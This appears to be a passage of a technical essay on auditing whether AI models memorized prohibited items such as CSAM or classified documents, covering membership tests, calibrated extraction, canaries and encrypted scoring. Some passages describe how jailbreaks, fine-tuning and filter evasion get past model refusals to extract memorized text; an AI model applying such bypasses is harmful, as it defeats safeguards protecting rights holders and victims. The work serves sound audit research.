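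Better-matched non-members do not fully solve this, because publishing a text also changes what other people write. In another of their examples, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also contains "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because so many pages discuss the books. A fair comparison would require a version of the web in which Rowling had picked the other name.

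Zhang and colleagues make this argument against people who accuse developers, but it applies with at least equal force to negative claims. Power has the same form:

power = Pr[the test flags x | the model trained on the data with x].

Measuring the test's power for x requires many training runs that include x. If x is CSAM, the developer would commit a crime in each run. Power measured on substitute items can be as misleading as the false-positive rate in the example. If training on x leaves a detectable trace in only half of all runs, but training on the substitutes always leaves one, the measured power is 100% while the true power for x is 50%.

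Unlike an outsider, a developer knows its own training procedure and most of its data, so it could in principle retrain the model without a suspected item and measure the test's false-positive rate properly. But it could then release the retrained model, whose training data is known to exclude the item, and would not need the test.

An uncertain false-positive rate can also weaken a negative result. If a test has 5% power and a true false-positive rate of 10%, a negative result raises a 10% chance of membership to about 10.5%, because members are less likely than non-members to trigger the test. A tester who believed the false-positive rate was 1% would instead report a slight reduction.

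Zhang and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can support an accusation that a model trained on particular data: random canaries, watermarked text, and verbatim extraction, which needs its own calibration. To use a canary, the data's owner picks one at random from a large set of N and publishes it with the data. If the model did not train on that canary, the chance that it ranks among the k most probable in the set is at most k/N. Each kind of evidence can limit the risk of a false accusation, but none limits the chance of missing an item that was in the training data. Differential privacy limits the power of every such test, so we should expect a negative result from a model trained with it even if the item was present.

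### PRISM

Shetty and colleagues designed a test, PRISM, that takes membership as its null hypothesis. It relies on how documents rank by difficulty for a language model. The same documents tend to be hard for two models that have not trained on a dataset. Training on the dataset makes the hardest documents easier and changes the ranking.

PRISM uses three models. The target is the one under test. The *reference* is an open model known not to have trained on the suspect dataset, for instance because its training ended before anyone published the data. The *distilled reference* stands in for a target that did train on the data. To make it, the tester fine-tunes the reference on the suspect dataset while also training it to match the target's token probabilities, a process known as distillation. The training loss is

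(1 − λ) × loss on the documents + λτ² × difference from the target's probabilities,

with λ = 0.7. The constant τ = 2 smooths the probabilities before the comparison.

The tester then calculates the Min-K%++ score of every document under each model. The Spearman correlation ρ measures how closely two models agree on the ranking, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relation. The test statistic is

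Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(distilled reference, target).

A positive Δ means the target ranks the documents more like the model that never trained on them, which suggests the target did not train on them either.

To check whether Δ could be positive by chance, the tester uses a *bootstrap*. The tester draws a new set of documents at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculates Δ, and does this 10,000 times. The p-value is one plus the number of draws with Δ ≤ 0, divided by 10,001. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the target did not train on the dataset.

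Shetty and colleagues tested PRISM on eight datasets of 359 to 990 documents each. They used models from the open Pythia family that had not trained on any of the datasets, plus a copy of the 410-million-parameter model that they had trained further on all eight. PRISM cleared the untrained models every time, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. It never cleared the trained copy, whose p-values ranged from 0.113 to 1. The results for two datasets show how it reached these answers:

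| Dataset | Had the target trained on it? | ρ with reference | ρ with distilled reference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | No | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.0001 |
| PubMed | Yes | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.000 |
| arXiv papers | No | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.0001 |
| arXiv papers | Yes | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.113 |

PRISM was also run on the trained copy with documents that had been kept out of its training but came from the same eight sources. It cleared seven of the sets and was inconclusive on the PubMed set (p = 0.84). This test is harder and more realistic because the model had trained on similar documents.

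In the last row of the table, the target had trained on the scientific papers, yet its ranking was still closer to the reference's than to the distilled reference's. Δ was positive for five of the eight datasets on which the copy had trained. PRISM gave the right answer in those cases only because the differences were too small to be statistically significant. If Δ stayed the same for the scientific papers and the sample grew from 500 to 2,000 documents, the p-value would fall to about 0.01 and PRISM would wrongly clear the model. The bootstrap controls how often PRISM concludes that Δ is positive when it is not. This controls false clearances only if training on a dataset always makes Δ zero or negative.

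The choice of reference model also affects the result. With references of 70 million and 160 million parameters, PRISM wrongly cleared the trained copy on three of the four datasets tested. Shetty and colleagues chose a value of λ that gave correct answers on a dataset where they already knew which models had trained on it, and lower values risked false clearances. A certifier who does not know the answer in advance cannot confirm that these settings suit a much larger model. The researchers also acknowledge that the further training only approximates full pretraining.

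The practical obstacles are more serious for prohibited items, because PRISM requires the tester to have the suspect dataset and train a model on it. With few exceptions, a developer is not allowed to possess CSAM or train on it. A government could run the test on its own classified documents if it had a capable reference model that had never been trained on them and access to the target model's token probabilities.

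PRISM also cannot judge a single item, because a ranking needs many documents, and its p-values became less stable with fewer than about 150. It cannot handle a dataset that was only partly included in training either. Suppose a police force tested a collection of 1,000 known prohibited texts against a model whose developer had missed 20 of them when filtering the training data. The ranking of the other 980 could easily produce a positive Δ and a low p-value, even though the model had trained on 20 prohibited texts.

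## What does a failed extraction attempt rule out?

Unlike membership inference, an extraction test checks whether the model can be made to output the item, which is closer to what a regulator or customer worries about. A success is strong evidence that the model memorized the item, provided the passage is too long and distinctive for the model to have predicted it without memorizing it. A failure may mean that the model did not memorize the item, or that the tester used an unsuitable prompt, made too few attempts or tested the wrong items.

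### The 50-token test

Developers who report how much a model has memorized often use a test called *discoverable extraction*. The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens, and lets it continue by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted if the model's next 50 tokens match the rest of the passage. The reported rate is the share of sampled passages that are extracted.

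The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on Google's family of open models, uses this test and also counts approximate matches, which were about 24 times as common as exact ones on average. Publishing only the exact rate would therefore leave out most of the near-copies. Google found no personal information in the outputs it classified as memorized, and reports this as a rate "below our detection thresholds". This is more accurate than claiming that the model had memorized none.

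The standard test makes one attempt per passage and gives a yes-or-no answer, so it can miss a passage that the model is able to reproduce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The open model Pythia 12B correctly continued a training passage for 36 tokens, but the correct 37th token was only its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different token, the text drifted away from the original, and the test recorded the passage as not extracted. Had the model got past that token, its first choice would have been correct all the way to the end. With ordinary random sampling, it produces the whole continuation 16.2% of the time, or about once in six attempts.

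Their alternative, *probabilistic extraction*, calculates the generation probability of the last 50 tokens directly, without sampling. If the result is p, the number of attempts needed to see the passage at least once with probability c is

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − c) / p.

For c = 95%, this is about 3/p. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies matched. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for language models that fill in their tokens over several steps instead of from left to right.

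Greedy decoding and repeated random sampling can give very different results for the same model. On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With random sampling and no limit on attempts, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. The two methods can also rank models differently. GPT-Neo 1.3B had a lower greedy rate than Pythia 1B, so it would look safer on the standard test, but with repeated sampling it reproduced more of the emails at every number of attempts.

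The exact calculation works only for exact copies. A 50-token passage has so many near-copies that adding up all their probabilities is impractical. Cooper and colleagues find some of the most probable near-copies and add up only those probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total. A lower bound is enough to prove that a model memorized a text, but a certifier needs an upper bound, which this method does not provide. The problem is worse for pictures, where almost every copy is a near-copy.

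### What an average rate hides

Model reports usually give one extraction rate for a large random sample. Cooper and colleagues' 2025 study of books shows that this rate is a poor guide to any particular item. They tested 14 models on 200 of the nearly 200,000 pirated books in the Books3 collection. They split each book into overlapping 100-token windows that started every ten characters, and counted the second half of a window as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it given the first half.

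For Llama 3.1 70B, only about 0.6% of random windows from the whole collection met this standard. But the model had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. More than half of the novel's text was in passages that the model would produce at least once in four attempts, given the 50 tokens before them. If the books were all about the same length, a random sample of 10,000 windows from Books3 would have a 5% chance of including even one from *1984*.

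The results also varied between models trained on the same book. The table shows how much of two novels lay in passages with a generation probability of at least 1% for three models trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Heavily memorized books tended to be popular ones, probably because quotations and extra copies of them are common online, but popularity only roughly predicts how much of a book a model memorizes. The researchers chose 100 of the 200 books at random, and one of these, *The Alchemist*, was 49% extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. Similar-sized models from two other companies reproduced only 4% to 6% of it.

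Memorization can also be concentrated in small parts of a book. The seven largest models had all memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain famous quotations. A certifier who sampled a few pages of a long classified report could miss a paragraph that the model had memorized because newspapers quoted it many times.

Most items therefore have a much lower chance of being extractable than the 0.6% average, and a few are almost certain to be extractable.

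### Calibrating against matched controls

The researchers in the book study deliberately set a high cutoff of 0.1%. When they ran the same procedure on a novel published after the models' training ended, no passage of its own prose had a generation probability above about one in 10¹⁵. They describe their figures as a lower bound on memorization, so the model may have memorized more of *Sandman Slim* than the 0.38% they reported.

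Cooper and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed cutoff with one calculated from matched controls. Earlier researchers had made similar comparisons informally. Hayes and colleagues, for example, checked that Pythia rarely reproduced emails it had not trained on, but those emails came from a dataset for testing spam filters and may have differed from the Enron emails in other ways.

The calibrated test has four steps:

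1. The tester chooses N matched controls, using the same selection rule as for the candidates.
2. The tester scores every control and candidate with the same model, prompt length and sampling rule.
3. For each candidate, the tester calculates a *conformal p-value*: p̂ = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1).
4. The tester declares the candidate memorized if p̂ is no greater than a false-positive rate α chosen in advance.

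With 5,000 controls and α = 0.1%, the candidate has to score higher than the fifth-highest control. If the candidate was not in the training data and resembles the controls, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 5,001 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top five, and so passes this threshold, is 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. This holds however the scores are distributed.

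The test also handles prompts that contain the answer. When the researchers told a chat model to repeat a passage, it reproduced 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of passages outside that data. Because the two rates are nearly equal, the test does not count the copying as evidence of memorization.

Cooper and colleagues ran their main experiment on OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of the model's training, and the controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The researchers tested continuations of two lengths after each passage's 50-token opening.

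| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive rate of that check | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Generation probability needed at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus false positives | 1.06% | 2.64% |

After calibration, 50-token continuations reveal more memorization than ten-token ones, although raw matches make the ten-token ones seem to reveal ten times as much. Many ten-token continuations are easy to guess, so one must be almost certain to appear before its probability counts as evidence. Hardly any 50-token continuations can be guessed, so even a probability of one in 100,000 is suspicious.

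Controls can also turn out to be training data. A careful search found that 12 of the 5,000 contained text from before the end of training. Most of the 12 had very high scores, which raised the threshold. At the strictest setting, removing all 12 increased the measured rate of memorization from 0.44% to 3.06%. Cooper and colleagues point out that such contamination only makes the test more conservative. That is true for someone accusing a developer of memorizing a text, but a certifier who kept the 12 controls would have missed about six-sevenths of the memorization that the test could otherwise detect.

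Using a second model as the control avoids the need for matched items, but it has a similar weakness. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) counts a piece of code as memorized only if the tested model reproduces it closely and a reference model does not. The reference model also reproduced a lot of the code. The paper suggests that some of this code was boilerplate that any model could predict, and that the reference model may have trained on nearly identical code. If it did, both models have memorized the code, and the comparison would wrongly count it as not memorized.

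### Thresholds for whole books

For single books, Cooper and colleagues compared each book in the training data with a later book by the same author. They removed the later book's quotations from older sources and set the threshold just above the highest score of the remaining text. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column shows how much text remains after multiplying the threshold by 100,000.

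| Book | Threshold | Text above threshold | Text above 100,000 × threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

The exact threshold has little effect on the amounts, since most of the text that clears it does so by a wide margin. But thresholds differ by a factor of a million between books, and for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B they range from 10⁻²² to 10⁻³⁶. A tester therefore cannot reuse a threshold from another text or model. To set one for a classified report, the tester would need comparable reports that were not in the model's training data.

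The thresholds are far below any probability a person could observe by sampling. A passage needs a generation probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to have a 95% chance of appearing in 100,000 attempts. At that level, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

### Why the test does not limit missed cases

The calibrated test limits how often text is wrongly flagged as memorized, but not how often memorized text is missed. Cooper and colleagues state that failing to clear the threshold is not evidence against memorization. The argument about ranks works because an item that was not in the training data should score like the controls. There is no similar argument for how a memorized item should score. It could score far above the controls, or it could score among them if the prompt fails to elicit it.

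Accepting more false positives helps somewhat, but even at a false-positive rate of 10% on the Wikipedia passages, the test flagged only about 28% of the training passages. The rest include passages that the model never memorized and may include others that it memorized too weakly for this procedure to detect, and the test cannot separate the two. To measure what share of memorized items the test misses, a tester would need items that resemble the prohibited ones and are known to be memorized.

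*Killer Instinct* is the best evidence here that a model has not memorized a particular text. But the result holds for 50-token prompts, and the researchers needed the full text of both the book and its control to obtain it.

### What zero hits in a sample show

Sometimes a developer samples the training data and finds nothing memorized at all. Suppose that a fraction r of all windows in the data would test positive. A randomly chosen window tests negative with probability 1 − r, so n independently chosen windows all test negative with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on r is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

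(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If r were any higher, the sample would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one hit.

For a million samples, the limit is three in a million, which sounds very low. But training datasets are enormous. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a model trained with differential privacy, gives a null result for about a million samples from a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. Cut into 100-token windows, such a dataset has 130 billion of them, and three in a million is 390,000. A clean result from a million random windows is therefore compatible with 390,000 memorized ones. (Google spread its samples evenly across its data sources, so the limit applies only approximately to that model, which also has a mathematical guarantee that does not depend on the sample.)

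This limit assumes that the test detects every memorized window in the sample. If it detects only a share π of them, the limit becomes 3/(πn). For Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted about 14% of the emails that unlimited sampling could produce. If a greedy test missed windows at the same rate here, the number of memorized windows compatible with a clean result would rise from 390,000 to about 2.7 million.

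Zero hits are even weaker evidence about a rare class of items. If one window in 100 million contains prohibited text, the dataset has about 1,300 such windows, but a sample of a million has a 99% chance of including none of them. The test would then miss them even if the model had memorized all 1,300 word for word. The tester would need about 300 million samples for a 95% chance of including at least one prohibited window.

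Surveyors usually deal with a rare group by sampling it separately. Here the tester would have to identify the prohibited windows first, but a developer who could identify them would have removed them before training.

A developer that still has the training data could avoid sampling by scoring all of it. Running 13 trillion tokens through a model once, without updating the weights, takes roughly a third of the computing needed for one pass of training. This would list every window that the model reproduces under the chosen procedure, including any prohibited ones that nobody had identified. At the 0.6% rate found for Llama 3.1 70B on Books3, the list would have 780 million entries, most of them harmless, and someone would still have to find the prohibited ones. The developer could instead remove everything on the list from the data and train a new model, but the near-duplicates that survive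 such deletions would remain a problem.

### Prompts and context

Every extraction result depends on the prompt. About 12.5% of *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A tester who had used only the standard 50-token prompts would have missed most of what the model could reproduce.

Some sections of *We Were Eight Years in Power* stayed below the 0.1% cutoff even with 800 tokens of the preceding text as the prompt, and lengthening the prompt gave diminishing returns. The Llama models did not reproduce the novel published after their training, however long the opening. This suggests that a long prompt brings out memorized text without creating false positives, so a certifier has good reason to use one. But a failed attempt with a long prompt still leaves a practically unlimited number of other prompts untested.

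Text placed before the opening can also change the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three chat models on 50,000 random passages of web text. They scored the 32 tokens after each opening, first with the opening alone and then with a document on an unrelated or related subject in front of it. The extra document more often lowered the number of extractable passages than raised it. However, some passages were extractable only with a document in front, so a test using the opening alone would have missed them.

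Most of the passages that changed were close to the cutoff, while strongly memorized ones stayed extractable in every condition. The cutoff was also low, at a generation probability of about one in nine million, so a passage just above it would take some 27 million attempts to produce with 95% confidence. The effect shrank as the openings became longer. A certifier could allow for this effect by leaving a wide safety margin below the cutoff. A fall in the average should not reassure the certifier, because an attacker can try every prompt with and without added context and keep whatever works.

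### Sampling rules and query budgets

The sampling rule can make text look impossible to generate when it is only improbable. Many researchers use *top-k sampling*, which restricts each step to the model's k most probable tokens, where k is often 40. With that setting, a passage containing even one token outside the top 40 has a generation probability of exactly zero. In the Wikipedia experiment, 89.6% of the 50-token controls had a probability of zero for this reason. When Cooper and colleagues sampled from the model's whole vocabulary instead, no passage did.

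Other ways of searching the model's outputs can find passages that sampling would miss. For *The Da Vinci Code*, one deterministic method took about as much computing as 20 random samples per passage. The text it recovered included 1.8% of the book that would have been unlikely to appear in 100,000 samples. Someone who certifies that an item would take more than 100,000 queries to extract therefore has to name the extraction method, because a better method may need fewer.

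The budget is hard to set. Hayes and colleagues suggest choosing one larger than an attacker's resources allow, and enforcing it by limiting how often users can query the model. This could work for a hosted service if the developer counts all users' queries together, because a million people who each try a prompt once have the same chance of producing a passage as one person who tries it a million times. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can enforce a limit.

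A tester who has to rely on sampling also needs many more attempts than the attacker. The 3/n rule for random windows also applies to repeated attempts with one prompt, so n failures show only that the generation probability is below about 3/n. After 100,000 failures, the probability could still be 3 × 10⁻⁵, and an attacker who made another 100,000 attempts would then have a 95% chance of success. To show that an attacker with m attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, the tester has to establish a probability below 0.01/m, which takes about 300 × m attempts without a success. For m = 100,000, that is 30 million attempts for every prompt.

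A tester who has the original text can calculate the model's probability of producing it from each prompt, instead of generating outputs and searching them for a copy. If the tester doesn't have the text, they might not recognize a copy among 30 million outputs.

### Refusals by a deployed model

Many people first try to extract an item by asking a public chatbot for it. A refusal does not show that the underlying model hasn't memorized the item, because safety training or an output filter may have caused the refusal. Without jailbreaks, Ahmed and colleagues would have recorded two failed extractions from commercial models that had memorized the books.

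A chatbot may also fail the standard test because it has learned to answer questions and follow instructions, so it responds to the opening of a passage with a comment or a summary instead of continuing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore ran their book experiments on models that simply continue text.

Output filters can make the standard test meaningless. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a filter that stops a model from producing any run of ten tokens that appears at least ten times in its training data. A model with this filter would almost never complete a frequently repeated 50-token passage exactly, but it might still produce a close paraphrase or a copy with small changes. The filter doesn't change the weights, so a tester who calculated generation probabilities directly from them would get the same result with or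 without the filter.

Safety training alters the weights, but further training can undo some of its effects. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models on the novels of Haruki Murakami and then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. None of those books were in the fine-tuning data, so any long passages the models reproduced from them must have come from earlier training. The effect varied by book. The longest continuous passage the Gemini model reproduced from Min Jin Lee's *Pachinko* was 5.4 times as long as the baseline, while for Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* it was only 1.2 times as long.

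A record of refusals can support a claim about a hosted service whose developer controls the filters, watches for misuse and does not let users retrain the model. None of these conditions holds for a model with published weights.

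## Can the weights be tested without holding the items?

A developer without the prohibited items can ask a custodian, which is legally allowed to hold them, to run the tests. The developer can also measure how readily the model memorizes harmless items, or examine the model's internals for signs of training on a whole category of material.

### Scoring by a custodian

Generation probabilities suit a custodian because calculating them produces no text. The custodian's program runs a passage through the model and looks up the probability of each actual next token, even when another token was more probable. The program never samples a token, so it outputs only a number.

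*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used such a score to find a secret that a simple generation test would have missed. The researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training data, then scored the sentence with every possible nine-digit number. The score was −log₂ of the sentence's probability, so each point lower doubles the probability. The inserted number had the lowest score, 14.63. The next lowest, 18.56, belonged to a number that differed by one digit, so the inserted number was about 15 times as probable. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding from the opening words would have produced a different number.

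To run this test, the custodian needs the items, matched controls, and either the weights or an interface that returns token probabilities. The test produces a list of items the model appears to have memorized. The custodian can then send the developer hashes of these items, which developers may lawfully hold, to use in searching its data. If an item scores like its controls, that is some evidence that the model has not memorized it, but the test can miss memorized items.

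For images, the closest equivalent is reconstruction error. The tester mixes a picture x with random noise,

noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and the diffusion model estimates the noise. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that the tester added, averaged over several draws. Training reduces this same error, so it tends to be lower for training images.

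Reconstruction error is less closely linked to copying than generation probability, which is the chance that the model outputs the passage. Reconstruction error does not directly give the chance that the model outputs the picture. Models also remove noise well from pictures they never trained on. When a is close to 1, most of the picture is still visible and any good model can clean it up.

For this reason, *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026) treats a low error as an incomplete sign of membership. The tester adjusts the text that guides the model and measures how far the error falls. The hypothesis is that it falls less for members, because training has left less room for improvement. This test needs a caption as well as a picture, and a custodian may not know which caption accompanied a photograph in the training data.

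The critical-scale method, which repeatedly feeds a model's output back into it, comes closer to detecting a stored copy. But it works by restoring the picture, so a hotline that is not allowed to generate CSAM would need legal advice before using it.

### Keeping the weights and the items apart

If a model's weights are public, a custodian can download them and score its items without the developer's help. If the weights are private, the developer may not want to share them, and the custodian cannot share the items.

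One solution is to run the test on isolated hardware, known as a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the memory the test uses, so the machine's owner cannot read it, and signs a statement of which program is running. The developer sends in encrypted weights, the custodian sends in encrypted items, and the program releases only the results they agreed on, such as the number of flagged items. Both parties have to trust the hardware's manufacturer and check that the program leaks nothing else.

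Confidential computing now slows a model only modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that response times rose more, by about 21% for one model and 27% to 30% for another. Response time matters little to a custodian who scores thousands of items in one batch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newer B200 chips lost 1% to 3% of throughput with a careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor.

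The alternative is fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The custodian encrypts a passage and sends it to the developer, who runs the model on it and returns an encrypted result that only the custodian can open. This tests the model without revealing the passage to the developer or the weights to the custodian.

Encrypted inference requires far more computation. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) describes a system that runs a 128-token input through all the layers of Llama 3 8B on one H100. It is 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system that took 1,651.9 seconds, so it needs about six minutes. The same calculation takes well under a second without encryption. Scoring 5,000 passages and 5,000 controls would therefore occupy one chip for about six weeks. That may be acceptable for a single audit of a small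 model, but the largest models have many times more parameters. *TurboFHE* (2026) describes a system that spreads the work over several chips, but still calls encrypted inference demanding in both computation and memory. The encrypted arithmetic is also approximate, so a tester should first check on harmless passages that it gives the same scores as the ordinary calculation, especially for very small probabilities.

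Encrypting the images may not make it legal for a developer to store them. US guidance counts data as CSAM if someone can convert it into such an image, so an encrypted photograph on a developer's server might qualify even if the developer has no key. A safer approach would be to install isolated hardware on the custodian's premises and send the encrypted weights there, so that the photographs never leave.

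Isolated hardware also makes it easier to check that the developer has supplied the right model. The hardware can report a hash of the weights it loaded, and the custodian can compare it with the hash of the released model. Homomorphic encryption alone does not prevent a developer from running the test on a cleaner model than the one it releases.

### What a custodian cannot test

A custodian can score only the items it holds. This is a serious limitation because many developers have already filtered their data with hashes of those same items. A clean result would then mostly confirm that the filter worked, without testing for the unlisted items it could not catch.

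Scoring listed items is still useful for finding altered copies that an exact hash missed. It can also test models trained before a developer adopted the current list.

Testing the model on items that a hotline listed after training ended could be more informative. Suppose a hotline adds 3,000 photographs that were already online while the developer was collecting data. A filter using the old list could not have caught even identical copies of them, so they resemble the items that worry the developer. If a test that detects every memorized photograph finds none among the 3,000, then at 95% confidence, the model has memorized at most about 0.1% of similar photographs.

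That limit applies to photographs in circulation, many of which may never have entered the training data. If only a tenth of the 3,000 did, the limit for photographs in the training data is about 1%. The new listings are also not a random sample of unlisted photographs, since hotlines may find widely circulated ones sooner.

A custodian could also follow Mai and colleagues' suggestion and test whether a model trained on any images of a particular person, rather than on a specific picture. This could cover unlisted photographs of a known victim, but a positive result might come from ordinary photographs of the same person. Mai and colleagues describe distinguishing the two cases as an open technical problem.

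Classified documents are easier in this respect, because the government that wrote them usually has the originals. It could in principle test the model for every document in an archive, including any that have leaked without its knowledge. The results would be sensitive, since a flagged document has probably been on the web. The government might therefore want to be the only party to receive them from the hardware, and then decide what to tell the developer.

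### Canaries and exposure

Harmless stand-ins can provide evidence about items that nobody has identified, because testing them shows how a training process handles items of a certain kind. The developer can hold the stand-ins, run every test and publish the results. The tests give a rate of memorization, but they don't show whether the model has memorized any particular prohibited item.

Canaries are artificial stand-ins that the developer adds to the training data. Carlini and colleagues make one by filling the blanks in a fixed format with random values, as in the sentence with the nine-digit number. After training, they rank the inserted version by probability among all the versions they could have inserted. If R is the set of possible versions,

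exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank.

With a billion possible numbers, the maximum exposure is log₂ 10⁹, or about 29.9. The inserted number ranked first, so it had the maximum exposure. If it had ranked 1,000th, its exposure would have been about 19.9.

The versions that the developer did not insert make good controls because the developer chose the inserted version at random. If the model has learned nothing about the inserted version, the chance of an exposure of at least e is about 2⁻ᵉ, so an exposure of 10 or more would occur by luck about once in a thousand draws. Scoring every version is often impractical, so the tester can score a random sample and estimate the inserted version's rank from the distribution of scores.

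Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. The researchers inserted canaries into the training data between 1 and 10,000 times and trained the full model on a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries had negligible exposure. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which was too low for the researchers' extraction method to recover it. By contrast, a translation model with a much smaller training set fully memorized a canary after four insertions.

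A developer could use such experiments to estimate q_k, the chance that an item seen k times is extractable. It would have to measure extraction as well as exposure, because even a canary with the highest possible exposure may be hard to generate, as the nine-digit number shows. The developer has to insert the canaries before training, so this method cannot test a model trained without them.

### Canaries that understate memorization

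A canary test may find little memorization because the developer chose canaries that are hard to memorize. Developers have often used strings of random tokens. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared these with more distinctive canaries.

The researchers fine-tuned models from four families on datasets that included conversations and restaurant descriptions. In their main tests, each canary was a normal passage followed by a one-token secret. They chose this token in one of three ways: at random, from the rarest tokens in the data, or from tokens that seldom follow the preceding one. In a fourth design, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and used them only as secrets. Training adjusts the numbers that represent a token only when the token appears, so a new token that appears in a canary leaves a clear trace.

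The researchers trained the model about once on each canary in the training set, then used a simple loss threshold to detect which canaries had been included. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, at a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 49.6% of the best-designed canaries and 4.2% of random ones.

The contrast was sharper in some experiments where the model learned to predict every token, as in pretraining. For the smallest GPT-2 model on the restaurant data, the test detected 25% of the new-token canaries and 0.6% of the random ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the result for random canaries is no better than guessing. A developer who used only random canaries would have found no sign of memorization, although the same training process left clear traces of other items.

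Panda and colleagues think this helps explain why developers reported little memorization while outside researchers kept extracting training data. The outside researchers looked for whatever was easiest to extract, but the developers had not chosen canaries that were especially easy to memorize.

Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, from 0.00002 to 0.00005 also nearly doubled detection of new-token canaries in Llama 3.2 1B, from 28.2% to 54.6%. The higher rate made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A developer therefore has to run the canary test with the same training settings it will use for the final model.

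Even well-designed canaries do not set an upper limit for every kind of item. The experiment measured whether a test could detect a one-token secret, not whether a model could reproduce a long passage. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which studies how to confine memorization to removable parts of a model, warns that random token sequences may not represent the documents that language models memorize. Its experiments therefore include repeated ordinary stories as well as canaries.

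### When a stand-in's rate carries over

A certifier does not need stand-ins that behave exactly like prohibited items. It is enough if they are at least as easy to extract at every duplicate count:

q_k(stand-in) ≥ q_k(prohibited item).

If the stand-ins are at least as likely to be extractable as the prohibited items, the stand-ins' rates give an upper limit on the expected number of extractable prohibited items. To justify that assumption, the developer has to consider everything that affects memorization.

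Frequency is the simplest to control. The stand-ins have to cover the range of times a prohibited item might appear in training, counting near-duplicates and repeated passes over the data. Rarity is harder to control, because a tester who has never seen the prohibited items cannot measure how unusual they are to the model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, pictures unlike the rest of the data left a trace after one copy, while more typical pictures left one only after about eight. Testing with ordinary photographs could therefore understate how much a model has memorized an unusual one.

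Format and position can matter as much as frequency. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled tests at OpenAI in which the researchers fine-tuned language models and models that also process images. In one set, GPT-OSS-20B learned to classify bank customers' questions. Each canary added a customer's name and a four-digit code that the model had to include in its answer. The researchers then removed the code from the question and measured its exposure, which could be at most 13.29.

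| How the canaries appeared in training | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| 64 times, with the code visible in the question | below 1.2 |
| 16 times, with the code hidden | 13.29 |
| 8 times early in training, constant learning rate | 3.68 |
| 8 times late in training, constant learning rate | 13.29 |
| 8 times early in training, falling learning rate | 8.76 |
| 8 times late in training, falling learning rate | 1.32 |
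| 4 times, with all other canaries also appearing 4 times | 3.36 |
| 4 times, mixed with canaries that appeared more often | 13.29 |

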